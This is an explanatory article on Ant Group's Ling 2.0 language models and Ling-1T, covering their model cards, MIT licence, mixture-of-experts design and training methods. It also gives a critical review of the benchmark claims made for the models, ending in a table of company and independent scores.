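# Ant Group's Ling 2.0 models and Ling-1T: the model cards and technical report

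## The three models, their documents and their licence

Ling 2.0 is a family of three large language models that the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group published in September and October 2025. Anyone may download and run them. The smallest, Ling-mini-2.0, fits on one or two graphics processors. The largest, Ling-1T, has a trillion parameters and needs a small cluster. Most of what outsiders know about how Ant Group made the models comes from their three model cards and one long technical report on all three, *Every Activation Boosted*. A model card is the page published with a model's files to describe its use, abilities, limits and licence.

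### Ant Group, Ling and Ring

Ant Group, which is based in Hangzhou and runs the payment service Alipay, releases its AI models through inclusionAI. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, inclusionAI describes itself as a series of open-source projects from Ant Group that work towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. When Ant Group announced Ling-1T, its chief technology officer, He Zhengyu, called such intelligence "a public good" and presented the open release as part of a commitment to that idea.

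In the same announcement, Ant Group sorts its models into series: Ling models are non-thinking language models, Ring models are thinking models derived from Ling, and Ming models also handle images, audio and video. A thinking model writes a separate, marked passage of reasoning before it answers, while a non-thinking model goes straight to the answer. Ling models can still work through a problem within the answer itself. Ling-1T's answers have plenty of room for this, since Ant Group reports that they average over 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

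Ant Group made both Ling-1T and a Ring model from one trillion-parameter base, and the metadata of inclusionAI's *Ring-1T-preview* list a Ling base as its starting point. Developers first train a base model to predict text, at great expense, and then teach it to follow instructions and solve problems in a cheaper stage called post-training. Ling and Ring are easy to mix up when looking up results. TechNode's *Ant Group open-sources Ring-1T-Preview, a trillion-parameter reasoning model scoring higher than GPT-5* (2025) is about Ring, the thinking model, and none of the scores in it belong to Ling-1T.

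### Sizes, context lengths and dates

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter is used to process every token, so a model twice the size takes about twice as much computation to run. All three Ling 2.0 models instead use a mixture of experts (MoE). Each MoE layer has many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing mechanism that sends each token to only a few of them. An MoE model therefore has two sizes, its total parameters, which determine how much memory it takes up, and its activated parameters, those used for any one token, which determine most of the computation.

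| Model | Total parameters | Activated per token | Context length | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 16 billion | 1.4 billion | 32K, extendable to 128K | September 2025 (repository created on the 8th) |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 103 billion | 6.1 billion | 32K, extendable to 128K | 17 September 2025 |
| Ling-1T | 1 trillion | 51 billion | 32K, extendable to 128K | 9 October 2025 |

The figures for the two larger models come from the technical report. In the model cards, inclusionAI rounds Ling-flash-2.0's total to 100 billion parameters and Ling-1T's activated count to about 50 billion.

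In its model cards, inclusionAI gives the whole family an activation ratio of 1/32, or about 3%, yet Ling-mini-2.0 activates nearly 9% of its parameters and Ling-1T about 5%. The figures differ because the ratio counts only experts. Other parts of the network work on every token, including the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. These parts account for a large share of a small model's activated parameters. The *Ling-mini-2.0* card lists 1.4 billion activated parameters, or 789 million excluding embeddings.

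A model's total size still limits who can run it. Ling-1T activates a twentieth of its parameters per token, but all trillion must be in memory, which takes about a terabyte even in FP8, a compact 8-bit number format. The sample commands in inclusionAI's *Ling-1T* card spread the model over 32 processors in four machines, while the corresponding example for Ling-mini-2.0 uses two processors. Many more people can therefore run the small model themselves, and most will only ever use Ling-1T through a hosting service.

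Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens. All three finished models have a context length of 32,768 tokens. A method called YaRN, which rescales how the model encodes each token's position, extends this to four times the length. Users of vLLM, a popular program for running models, have to turn on the longer context themselves by adding a setting to the configuration file.

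The release date of Ling-mini-2.0 is the least certain of the three. PromptLayer's *Ling-mini-2.0*, a third-party listing, gives 8 September 2025 as the date the repository was created, but a developer can create a repository some days before making it public. inclusionAI's news list dates the base version of Ling-flash-2.0 to 17 September, and the model's card offers the base and finished versions together. The launch date of Ling-1T is firmer because the press release from Ant Group (2025) is dated 9 October.

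Ring models came out between the Ling releases. inclusionAI's *Ling-flash-2.0* card introduces that model as the third on the Ling 2.0 architecture, after Ling-mini-2.0 and the thinking model Ring-mini-2.0. At the trillion scale, however, Ring-1T-preview came first, appearing at the end of September, more than a week before Ling-1T.

### What the documents contain

The cards came out with the models and read partly as launch announcements and partly as manuals. Those for Ling-mini-2.0 and Ling-flash-2.0 are organised similarly. In each, inclusionAI first gives the model's size and main selling points, then names the benchmarks it ran and the rival models it compared, and argues that the model is fast and efficient. It then provides download links, sample code and instructions for running the model. The Ling-mini-2.0 card also has a section on training, with a table comparing the model's training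 speed in tokens per second on 8, 16 and 32 processors with that of two dense models of about eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Neither card has a section on limitations.

In the Ling-1T card, inclusionAI names three weaknesses: an attention mechanism that needs relatively heavy computation on long texts, limited ability as an agent (in long exchanges, memory and the use of tools), and occasional lapses in following instructions or "role confusion". The card also covers method more fully than the other two, with passages on the architecture, pre-training and the reinforcement learning that followed. Each passage runs to a paragraph or two and gives results without the experiments behind them. The card is also the most promotional of the three. inclusionAI calls Ling-1T "the best open-source flagship non-thinking model" and says the model generated the benchmark charts on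 the page.

Only the technical report describes the experiments. It is dated 24 October 2025, was posted to the preprint server arXiv the next day and was revised on 7 November. It treats the three models as one design at different scales and covers the architecture, the training data, each stage of training and the engineering that made a trillion-parameter run possible. For more than two weeks after the launch of Ling-1T, before the report appeared, the model card and the press release were the main public account of how Ant Group had built it.

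The cards have also changed since launch. The Ling-1T card now ends with a citation of the technical report, which did not exist on launch day. In another edit, inclusionAI turned several mentions of the model's name into links to ZenMux, a commercial hosting service, tagged for tracking. Neither change affects a technical claim, but a careful comparison with the pages early users saw would require the edit history.

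### The MIT License

Each of the three cards has the same single sentence on licensing: "This code repository is licensed under the MIT License." The repositories hold mainly weights, the files of trained parameters, and very little code. inclusionAI almost certainly means to license the weights too, although a narrow reading would cover only the scripts. The sentence probably came from the project's code repository on GitHub, which is also under the MIT License, according to SourcePulse's *Ling-V2 by inclusionAI*.

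The metadata, a short machine-readable header on every Hugging Face page, is better evidence. Its licence field covers the whole repository, including the weights. The headers of the Ling-1T card and inclusionAI's *Ling-mini-2.0* both read "license: mit". The evidence for Ling-flash-2.0 is second-hand. NexVeridian's *Ling-flash-2.0-4bit*, a compressed conversion of the model for Apple computers, has the same tag.

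The MIT License is one of the shortest and most permissive licences in common use. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the licensed material free of charge, provided that every copy or substantial portion includes the copyright notice and the licence text. A company may fine-tune Ling-1T on its own data, build a paid product on the result and keep its changes secret. The licence also has no list of forbidden uses, which some developers include in custom licences for their models, so Ant Group has no contractual means of objecting to what people do with the weights.

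The other half of the text protects the licensor. It provides the material "as is", without any warranty, including that it is fit for a particular purpose or infringes nobody's rights, and it excludes liability for any resulting damage. In the Ling-flash-2.0 card, inclusionAI advertises results on benchmarks for finance and healthcare, which it describes as "key regulated industries". A bank or clinic that adopts the model because of those results does so at its own risk.

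The MIT License leaves some legal uncertainty when applied to model weights. It was written long before language models, and its terms cover "software" and its documentation, with no mention of weights, training data or patents. In many countries, it is still unclear whether copyright covers trained parameters at all. In practice, developers treat an MIT tag on weights as permission to do nearly anything with them, and Ant Group would struggle to argue otherwise after calling the release open source.

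### What Ant Group did not open

Ant Group calls the models "open source", but "open weights" is more exact. Open weights are parameters that anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Outsiders can use the weights to test a model, alter it and study its internal workings, but they would also need the data and code to check what went into it or reproduce it from scratch.

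The European Open Source AI Index, a database with Dutch public funding, records how open developers have made their models. Its entry on this family, *Ling* (2026), covers the later Ling-2.5-1T and the thinking model Ring-2.5-1T. The assessors found that the weights of both models were available and that the licence was an approved open-source one. They also found fine-tuning datasets on Hugging Face. But Ant Group had not disclosed the pre-training data, and the assessors found no training code, datasheet, preprint or information on hardware.

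That verdict applies only partly to Ling 2.0. The older generation has a technical report, and inclusionAI published some training software with it. The Ling-mini-2.0 card offers the team's FP8 training method, what inclusionAI calls a complete framework for pre-training and fine-tuning, and a demonstration script. The script shows how to continue training from a finished checkpoint, a saved state of the model. Nobody could use it to repeat the original run, because the data are missing. On this central point, the finding for the later models also holds for Ling 2.0, which learned from more than 20 trillion tokens. The cards give the number of tokens and describe their quality in general terms, but include no dataset or list of sources.

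inclusionAI also released less for the larger models. For Ling-mini-2.0 it released the finished model, the base model and four pre-training checkpoints, taken after 5, 10, 15 and 20 trillion tokens. Researchers can use these checkpoints to study how an ability develops during training, which very few developers make possible. For Ling-flash-2.0 it released only the base and finished models. inclusionAI makes its largest claims about Ling-1T, but outsiders can examine that model least, because its card offers only the finished model and no training software.

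### Later Ling models

Ling 2.0 is no longer Ant Group's best model series. In February 2026 Ant Group released Ling-2.5-1T, which takes up to a million tokens of context, and the 2.6 generation followed in April with a model of 104 billion parameters, according to CnTechPost's *Ant Group open-sources Ling-2.6-flash, targeting agent workflows* (2026). The Ling name no longer denotes only non-thinking models, since inclusionAI's later *Ling-3.0-flash* is a "hybrid reasoning model". The newest models are multimodal. Ling-3.2-flash, with 560 billion parameters, came out on 5 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Ant launches Ling-3.2-flash multimodal model with million-token context* (2026). The weights of the smaller Ling-3.2-air followed on 24 November, again under the MIT License, according to TechNode's *Ant releases Ling-3.2-air multimodal model under MIT license* (2026).

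## How the models were built and trained

A trillion-parameter training run is too expensive for trial and error, so the Ling team at Ant Group made most of the choices behind Ling-1T by testing much smaller models and applying the results at larger scale. It describes the process in its technical report, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), and in two papers from July 2025, one on the design of the experts and one on the learning rate. The team measured most of the gains it credits to its methods in its own tests on these smaller models.

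### The expert layers

Ling-1T has 80 layers. The first four are dense, and each of the other 76 has 256 routed experts and one shared expert. For every token, a router scores the routed experts and picks eight. The shared expert processes every token and handles what all inputs have in common. The two smaller models have fewer and narrower layers, but the same number of experts in each non-dense layer.

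The activation ratio of 1/32 in inclusionAI's model cards is based only on the routed experts, of which 8 of 256 (3.1%) are active. In the technical report, the Ling team includes the shared expert in both the active and total counts, which gives 9 of 257, or about 3.5%.

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn little. Many developers correct this with a penalty in the training objective, which can interfere with learning to predict text. The Ling team instead follows DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese MoE model, and adds a small bias to each expert's score. Training raises the bias of underused experts and lowers that of overused ones. The team modified this method by subtracting the average adjustment each time, which keeps the biases centred on zero.

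Ling-1T also has an extra layer that learns to predict one token further ahead (multi-token prediction). Errors in this second prediction count a tenth as much as errors in the main one. The team found that the extra task improved results in code and mathematics at several model sizes.

### Efficiency leverage and the sevenfold gain

The team based the sparse design on what it calls the Ling scaling law. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived the law in *Towards Greater Leverage* from over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. Their central measure, efficiency leverage, is the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss (the error in predicting the next token) divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. At a leverage of 2, the MoE model needs half the compute. If both models train on the same amount of text, leverage equals the dense model's compute per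 token divided by the MoE model's.

The activation ratio matters most. The researchers enlarged the pool of experts the router chose from while keeping the number of active experts, and so the compute per token, fixed. Loss fell every time the pool grew, down to the lowest ratio they tried, 0.8%. Leverage also rose with total training compute. Making the experts smaller lowered loss up to a granularity of about 12 and raised it beyond that. The researchers define granularity as twice the width of the model divided by the width of one expert, so a higher number means smaller experts. Other choices, such as the number of shared experts, made little difference, and one shared expert was enough for large runs.

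The law combines the three main factors in one formula:

EL = Â^(α + β log G + γ (log G)²), where α = a + d log C

Here EL is efficiency leverage, G is granularity and C is training compute. Â is the activation ratio, corrected so that the benefit of lowering it levels off at very low values. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the experiments. Because Â is below 1, leverage grows as the exponent becomes more negative. Both papers describe d as positive, but the fitted value is −0.076, and d must be negative for leverage to rise with compute.

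The formula predicts a leverage of over 7 for a budget of 10²² floating-point operations, an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12. Tian and colleagues tested this with a pilot model, Ling-mini-beta, which activates 12 of 384 routed experts plus a shared one. It has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion per token. They trained it on a trillion tokens alongside a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters, which has about seven times as many active parameters. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. The pilot averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, although the dense model scored much higher on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks (48.0 against 35.7).

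This is decent evidence for a small model, but for Ling-1T the sevenfold figure is an extrapolation. The experiments on expert design used at most 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and the Ling team says trillion-scale training takes more than 10²⁵, over 30,000 times as many. The released models also have a granularity of 8, at the lower end of the range the team considers best, because activating eight experts gave a better balance between training speed and performance. A direct test would need a dense model of roughly 350 billion parameters trained on the same data, and the team reports none. It instead cites the released models' benchmark scores, which are weaker evidence because the rival models were trained on different data.

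Leverage also measures only arithmetic, not memory or the time processors spend exchanging data, and Tian and colleagues assume that the factors in the formula act largely independently. *Every Activation Boosted* acknowledges that without engineering work, the team's sparse architecture "offers no performance advantage over dense models".

The team also used the scaling laws to test other ideas with less compute. In what it calls a wind tunnel, it trained five models with between 500 million and 8 billion parameters, with and without a proposed change, and checked whether the benefit held as the models grew. Its older test was to train one Ling-mini-2.0 on 400 billion tokens, but a single run gives no trend to extend to a trillion parameters. The five runs together used 35% as much compute as the older test.

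### Pre-training on 20 trillion tokens

The team trained Ling-1T on its first 20 trillion tokens in passages of up to 4,000 tokens. Mathematics and code rose from 32% of the data in the first half of this stage to 46% in the second, and web pages and other general texts made up the rest. About 4% of the data in this stage was multilingual, covering some 30 languages besides the main two, Chinese and English.

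The technical report lists the kinds of sources used for the training data and gives some of their sizes. The code came largely from GitHub, where the team collected 2.7 trillion tokens in 660 programming languages and graded them by quality. The mathematics corpus, of more than 1.8 trillion tokens, combines web pages, textbooks, papers and problem banks with synthetic questions and answers. The team also had language models rewrite some of the harder general texts, for example as questions and answers or in the style of Wikipedia.

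To check the code corpus, the team trained a one-billion-parameter model on code alone. After 2.3 trillion tokens, it matched or beat Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a somewhat larger model from Alibaba, on common coding tests. The team then continued training on the mathematics corpus and reported similar results against Alibaba's small mathematics model. These small-scale tests suggest that the corpora are good, but they don't show how much of Ling-1T's ability comes from the 46%.

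The team trained all three models in FP8, which takes less memory and time than BF16, the usual 16-bit format, but rounds numbers more coarsely. One extreme value can reduce the precision of all the numbers that share its scale, so the team gave each small block of numbers its own scale. On Ling-1T, FP8 made training about 15% more efficient. The two documents differ on how much FP8 affected accuracy. In the model card, inclusionAI reports a loss within 0.1% of that of BF16 training over a trillion tokens. *Every Activation Boosted* reports a gap that stays within 0.25% and averages about 0.1% over 900 billion tokens. Both gaps are small, but each comparison covers only about a twentieth of the pre-training run.

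The engineering brought larger savings than the number format. On 2,016 Nvidia Hopper processors, a series of changes raised the share of theoretical capacity used for the model's calculations from 16.9% to 31.4%. The largest gain came from dividing the layers more evenly among the processors, so that fewer stood idle waiting for others. The team also tried the well-known technique of overlapping calculation with the exchange of data between experts, but routing in the early layers was too uneven for this to save much time.

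### Mid-training and chain of thought

The next stage was mid-training, which falls between general pre-training and fine-tuning. The team trained the models on 150 billion tokens that included longer texts, to extend the context from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. It then trained them on another 600 billion tokens that included chain-of-thought (CoT) data, texts that work through a problem step by step. Developers have often left CoT data to post-training, but the Ling team argues that introducing it earlier raises the performance a model can reach in later training.

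Its comparison of base models with and without the CoT data supports this for difficult problems. The base version of Ling-mini-2.0 solved 2% of the 2025 AIME problems without the data and 44% with it. With the data, Ling-1T's base model rose from 67% to 83% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but scored slightly lower on Omni-MATH, a harder set. Scores on knowledge tests barely changed. In a further experiment with Ling-mini-2.0, the version with CoT data was still ahead after fine-tuning and 450 steps of reinforcement learning.

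### Averaging checkpoints

The Ling team kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up and averaged saved checkpoints instead of lowering the rate towards the end of training. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it so that the model settles near a good solution instead of jumping around it. They must then decide in advance when to start lowering it and how long to take, and to train for longer later, they have to go back to a point before the decline.

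A small example shows why this has a similar effect. Take a checkpoint θ₀ and three later ones, θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. Each later one equals the checkpoint before it minus one update (g₁, g₂ and g₃ in turn). Three of the four checkpoints include g₁, two include g₂, and only the last includes g₃. The plain average is therefore

(θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) / 4 = θ₀ − 0.75g₁ − 0.5g₂ − 0.25g₃

The weights 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 correspond to a learning rate that falls linearly. Reversing the calculation gives the share each checkpoint should have for any falling schedule. Here, the last checkpoint gets the last weight, 0.25. Each earlier one gets its own weight minus the next, 0.5 − 0.25 and 0.75 − 0.5, and the starting checkpoint gets the remainder, 1 − 0.75. All four shares are 0.25. A nonlinear schedule would give unequal shares.

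In practice the match is not exact, because with a falling learning rate the model would have reached different points along the way and computed different updates from them. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested the method on a Ling-mini model of 16 billion parameters. The researchers took a checkpoint after 10.2 trillion tokens and trained it on 400 billion more, once with a falling rate and once with a constant rate and averaging. Averaging scored 63.95 across their benchmarks, against 62.67 for the falling rate, and kept most of that lead after fine-tuning. Its loss was slightly worse, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the model generalises better. A gap of this size from one pair of runs is modest evidence of better quality. The gain in flexibility is clearer, because the team can try many schedules without training again.

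For the final Ling 2.0 models, the team averaged the 32 checkpoints from late mid-training that did best in validation.

### Fine-tuning in two modes

Post-training began with examples of good answers in two formats. Each example started with an instruction that set the format. After "detailed think off" the model answers directly, and after "detailed think on" it writes a long, marked passage of reasoning and then a separate answer. The examples included mathematics, code, creative writing, and industrial tasks in finance, medicine and logistics.

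The team then chose a checkpoint from which to start reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model produces its own answers and training favours those that earn a high reward. It looked for potential rather than average performance, since reinforcement learning can turn an occasional success into a regular one. Its test, ApexEval, gives a model several attempts at each problem and records whether any succeeds.

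### Evo-CoT and the reward for length

The team's reinforcement learning method, Evo-CoT, starts in the direct mode, without the marked reasoning passage. The aim is for the model to reason at length on hard problems and answer easy ones quickly. Its reward has these parts:

- Correctness: 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- Length: a bonus or penalty that depends on how long the answer is compared with other attempts at the same problem.
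- Format: a penalty of 0.5 if the answer contains the markers of a "think" passage.
- Extras for particular tasks: for web pages, for example, a second model judges a screenshot of the result.

Because of the format penalty, any reasoning has to go into the answer itself, which helps explain Ling-1T's long answers to AIME problems.

To compute the length reward, the team samples several answers and places each on a scale from the shortest to the longest:

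p = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct answer receives p times a coefficient α. A wrong answer receives the same amount if p is negative and zero otherwise. If the sampled answers range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a 2,000-token answer is a quarter of the way from the shortest to the longest, so p is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

| Length in tokens | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
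|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.5α | 0 |
| 2,000 | +0.25α | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000 | −0.25α | −0.25α |
| 5,000 | −0.5α | −0.5α |

A wrong answer therefore earns no reward for being short, and a long answer is penalized whether or not it is correct. The team sets α high for easy tasks and low for hard ones. If the reward is the sum of its parts, even the longest correct answer scores higher than any wrong one, provided α is below 2.

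The team also describes this reward as a penalty for exceeding a length limit that depends on difficulty, but the formula has no such limit. The formula scores each answer only against the others in its group, and a shorter correct answer always earns more than a longer one. Only a small α protects long reasoning on hard problems, and the team does not publish the values of α it used.

### LPO, between tokens and whole answers

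The Ling team uses an algorithm called Linguistic-unit Policy Optimization (LPO) to update the model's parameters based on rewards. LPO is a variant of two earlier algorithms, GRPO and GSPO. All three compare each answer's reward with the average of its group and make the text of better answers more likely. To avoid changing the model too much at once, they divide the probability the updated model gives a piece of text by the probability the old model gave it, and stop moving the probability further when this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. The algorithms differ in how long that piece of text is.

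GRPO computes a ratio for every token. This causes trouble in MoE models, because a small update can send the same token to different experts and make its probability jump. According to *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), the paper that introduced GSPO, such jumps can stop GRPO from converging. GSPO takes the geometric mean of the ratios over the whole answer, which smooths out the jumps. But it treats thousands of tokens of reasoning as one block, a weakness that *HISPO* (2026) and *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) both identify.

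LPO takes the geometric mean of the token ratios in each sentence, using common punctuation marks as boundaries, and allows a mean between 0.97 and 1.03. If a sentence has two tokens, one now 1.5 times as likely as before and the other 0.7 times, each ratio is far outside that range, but their mean is about 1.02, so the model can still learn from the sentence. If the mean for another sentence in the same answer is too far from 1, LPO limits only that sentence's effect on the update.

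In the Ling-1T card, inclusionAI credits the method with "precise alignment between rewards and reasoning behavior". This overstates the method's precision, because every sentence in an answer still shares that answer's single reward. If a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, the mistaken step gets the same reward as the step that corrected it.

The evidence for LPO is a set of training curves in *Every Activation Boosted*. LPO's reward rises more smoothly than that of GRPO and two versions of GSPO, and the team reports gains of around 10% on difficult reasoning benchmarks. The curves do not show which part of the method helps. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), outside researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter MoE model with GSPO's limit on the ratio, but without using the ratio to scale the updates. The learning curves mostly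 overlapped with those of full GSPO, so the limit seemed to account for most of GSPO's effect. The same may be true of LPO, but the Ling team did not test the limit and the scaling separately.

### Comparing answers in an arena

A poem or a piece of advice can't be checked against a correct answer, and a model that scores such texts one at a time tends to score them erratically. The team instead uses the Group Arena Reward (GAR). The model in training writes several answers to a request, and a second language model compares every pair, which takes 28 comparisons for eight answers. An answer's reward combines the results of its comparisons. Relative scores are enough because the update depends only on how an answer compares with the rest of its group. The drawback is that the best of a group of poor answers is still rewarded.

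The judging model uses written rubrics that the team calls RubriX. There are versions for writing, translation, long answers, emotional dialogue and other tasks. They cover qualities such as clarity, coherence, creativity and adherence to instructions, but the team lists no criterion for harm. The team reports that GAR raised consistency scores in open-ended evaluations by 2% to 10%, but describes no experiment to support that range.

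## Benchmark claims, outside tests and reception

In the Ling-1T card, inclusionAI claims that the model "consistently demonstrates superior complex reasoning ability and overall advantage" over leading rivals in code, mathematics and logic. *Every Activation Boosted* gives the fullest set of scores behind this claim, in a 36-row table comparing Ling-1T with four other models. Ling-1T has the highest score in 23 rows: eight of nine for mathematics, four of five for reasoning, five of eight for coding, four of five for writing and conversation, but only two of seven for knowledge. It does not lead in the single row for tool use or the single row for following instructions.

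| Benchmark | What it tests | Ling-1T | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Puzzles with coloured grids | 43.81 | 22.19 (Kimi K2) |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 61.68 | 48.95 (Kimi K2) |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 70.42 | 70.10 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| HMMT 2025 | Harder competition mathematics | 47.08 | 60.73 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 72.98 | 76.23 (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
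| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 86.11 | 90.99 (Kimi K2) |
| Aider-Edit | Editing existing code | 83.65 | 89.85 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| MedXpertQA | Expert medical questions | 22.33 | 44.82 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Ling-1T came first in 23 of 36 rows, so "overall advantage" is a fair description, but "consistently" overstates the results. It came last of the five models on Aider-Edit, although inclusionAI names software development as one of its strengths. It scored half as much as Gemini on MedXpertQA, even though the fine-tuning data included medical tasks. In seven rows, including four that it leads, less than a point separates Ling-1T from its nearest competitor, which is too close to mean much. Some rows also overlap, since one consists of the science and engineering questions from another, and two score the same test, Arena Hard, in different ways.

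### The choice of rivals

All four competing models ran with little or no thinking before answering. The team switched thinking off for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and used OpenAI's GPT-5-main, the version of GPT-5 that answers directly. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was a non-thinking model. The team limited Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of thinking, enough for a few sentences.

This is a reasonable way to compare non-thinking models, but it limits the conclusions the scores can support. Two of the rivals, GPT-5 and Gemini, ran well below the settings their developers recommended for hard problems, and a customer choosing a model for competition mathematics in October 2025 could have turned thinking on.

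inclusionAI's narrower claim, that Ling-1T was the best open-source flagship non-thinking model, holds up better. Against DeepSeek and Kimi K2 alone, the two open models in the table, Ling-1T came first in 27 of 36 rows. But the table leaves out Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open non-thinking model from Alibaba. It was an obvious rival, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records its addition to a web development ranking on 20 October 2025, four days before the date on the technical report.

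The writing and conversation rows, which the Ling team groups under "alignment", need a different caution because language models grade the answers. Ling-1T had already trained against a judging model that compared its answers in pairs, so it may have learned to write answers that such models rate highly. Arena Hard has a second score that corrects for length and formatting, which gives some idea of how much presentation matters. With this correction, Ling-flash-2.0's score fell from 61 to 49. Ling-1T's score hardly changed, but Kimi K2's rose by seven points and overtook it.

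### Accuracy and length on AIME 2025

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each counts for 3.3 percentage points. Ling-1T's 0.32-point lead over Gemini is about a tenth of one problem. The 70.42% score must be an average over repeated attempts, since no whole number of correct answers out of 30 gives that percentage. Another set of problems could easily reverse the order. Ling-1T led Gemini by 2.7 points on the 2024 exam but trailed it by almost 14 points on HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT.

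The exam was also public for months before the models came out. The team says it removed test problems from the training data, but outsiders can't check this because Ant Group has not released the data. Comparing scores on the two years of AIME provides a rough check. Ling-1T scored about 10 points lower on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, while its rivals' scores fell by between 7 and 17 points. These results don't suggest that Ling-1T had memorised the older exam more than its rivals had, though contamination of both years would not show up in this comparison.

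inclusionAI makes a second claim about AIME 2025, that Ling-1T "extends the Pareto frontier" of accuracy against reasoning length. A model is on this frontier if no other model in the comparison matches its accuracy with shorter answers. The most accurate model is therefore always on it, however much it writes. Ling-1T owes that guaranteed place to its tenth of a problem over Gemini. Had Gemini scored half a point more, Ling-1T would have needed shorter answers than Gemini's to stay on the frontier.

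The team's chart for the claim plots accuracy against average tokens, on a scale from about 1,000 to 6,000. Ling-1T averages over 4,000, in the upper half of that range. It is more accurate than DeepSeek (55.21%), Kimi K2 (50.16%) and Claude Opus 4.1 without extended thinking (37.55%), but it also writes out much of its reasoning. The chart includes no models with a full thinking budget. Comparing Ling-1T with them would be the most meaningful test of "efficient thinking", because they use the most tokens and usually score higher.

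### The base models and the sevenfold claim

The team also supports its claim of sevenfold efficiency by comparing benchmark results for base models, before post-training. It concludes that Ling-mini-2.0 performs about as well as Alibaba's dense Qwen3-8B with less than a seventh of the activated parameters, excluding embeddings. With embeddings included, the ratio is closer to a sixth.

On the 30 benchmarks in this comparison, Ling-mini-2.0 beat Qwen3-8B on 18, tied on one and lost on 11. Sixteen of the wins were in mathematics and code, where it lost only once. It won none of the six knowledge tests, scoring 47.70 against 50.83 on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult exam questions. It also lost on all four multilingual tests, one of them by 15 points. The two models are comparable on average, but a user working in Thai or Portuguese would notice that Ling-mini-2.0 is weaker.

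Much of the advantage also comes from data. The team tested a second version of Ling-mini-2.0, trained without chain-of-thought texts, and it beat Qwen3-8B on only 12 of the 30 benchmarks. The largest difference between the two versions was on AIME 2025, where the one trained without these texts scored 2% and the one trained with them scored 44%. Qwen3-8B scored 13.54%. Both versions had the same architecture, so the lead over Qwen3-8B on that test was due to the texts alone.

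Ling-flash-2.0 had similar results. Its base model beat ByteDance's dense Seed-OSS-36B on 16 of 26 benchmarks, including seven of the eight for code, but lost on all four multilingual tests. Ling-1T's base model beat Kimi K2's on 13 benchmarks, tied on two and lost on 11. Kimi K2 is also a mixture-of-experts model, so this result doesn't show how Ling-1T compares with dense models.

The team ran all the base models in its own internal framework, so every model faced the same prompts. However, base models are bad at following instructions, which the team warns "can lead to misleading evaluations". The MATH score of DeepSeek-V3.1's base model looks like an example. That model, with 671 billion parameters, got 35.64%, while Ling-mini-2.0 got 61.96% even without the chain-of-thought data. DeepSeek's model probably scored so low because it often failed to give its answer in the form the grader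 expected, since the team showed the models no worked examples on this test.

### "Emergent" tool use

In the model card, inclusionAI presents tool use as an example of "emergent" ability at the trillion-parameter scale. Ling-1T scored about 70% on BFCL V3, which tests whether a model calls the right software function with the right arguments. According to inclusionAI, it reached this score after light instruction tuning, without large-scale training on records of agents performing tasks.

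Ling-1T's score of 69.64 is good, just behind Kimi K2, a model built for agentic work, and well ahead of GPT-5-main at 50.27. The word "emergent" is harder to justify, because it usually refers to an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones suddenly have. Ling-mini-2.0 scored 53.71 on the same test and Ling-flash-2.0 scored 59.14, which looks like ordinary improvement with size. It is also unclear how little practice Ling-1T had with tools. The team's reward system includes simulated environments for software engineering, databases and web browsing, where a model could learn to use tools without any recorded examples.

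A single function call is also a small part of an agent's work, which involves making many calls in sequence, noticing when one has failed and keeping track of what the user wanted. inclusionAI acknowledges in the same card that Ling-1T has "limited agentic ability", and outside tests support this.

### What outside testers found

Most of the independent scores come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests on many models. Its page *Ling-1T Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* now marks Ling-1T, the largest model, as deprecated. Other sites republish the firm's results. LLMBase's *inclusionai Models* credits it for the Ling-flash-2.0 scores. Opper, a company that routes requests to AI models, does not name a tester in its listings *Ling-1T* and *Ling-mini-2.0*, but it uses Artificial Analysis's index and much the same tests.

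In the table below, the first number in each cell is Ant Group's and the second is the outside one.

| Test | Ling-mini-2.0 | Ling-flash-2.0 | Ling-1T |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 46.7 / 49 | 55.8 / 65.3 | 70.4 / 71 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 58.7 / 56 | 68.1 / 65.7 | 73.0 / 72 |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.1 / 67 | 77.1 / 77.7 | 82.0 / 82 |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.7 / 43 | 51.4 / 58.9 | 61.7 / 68 |
| IFBench | none / 24 | none / 34.4 | none / 35 |
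| τ²-Bench Telecom | none / 13 | none / 20.8 | none / 33 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | none / 1 | none / 10.6 | none / 11 |

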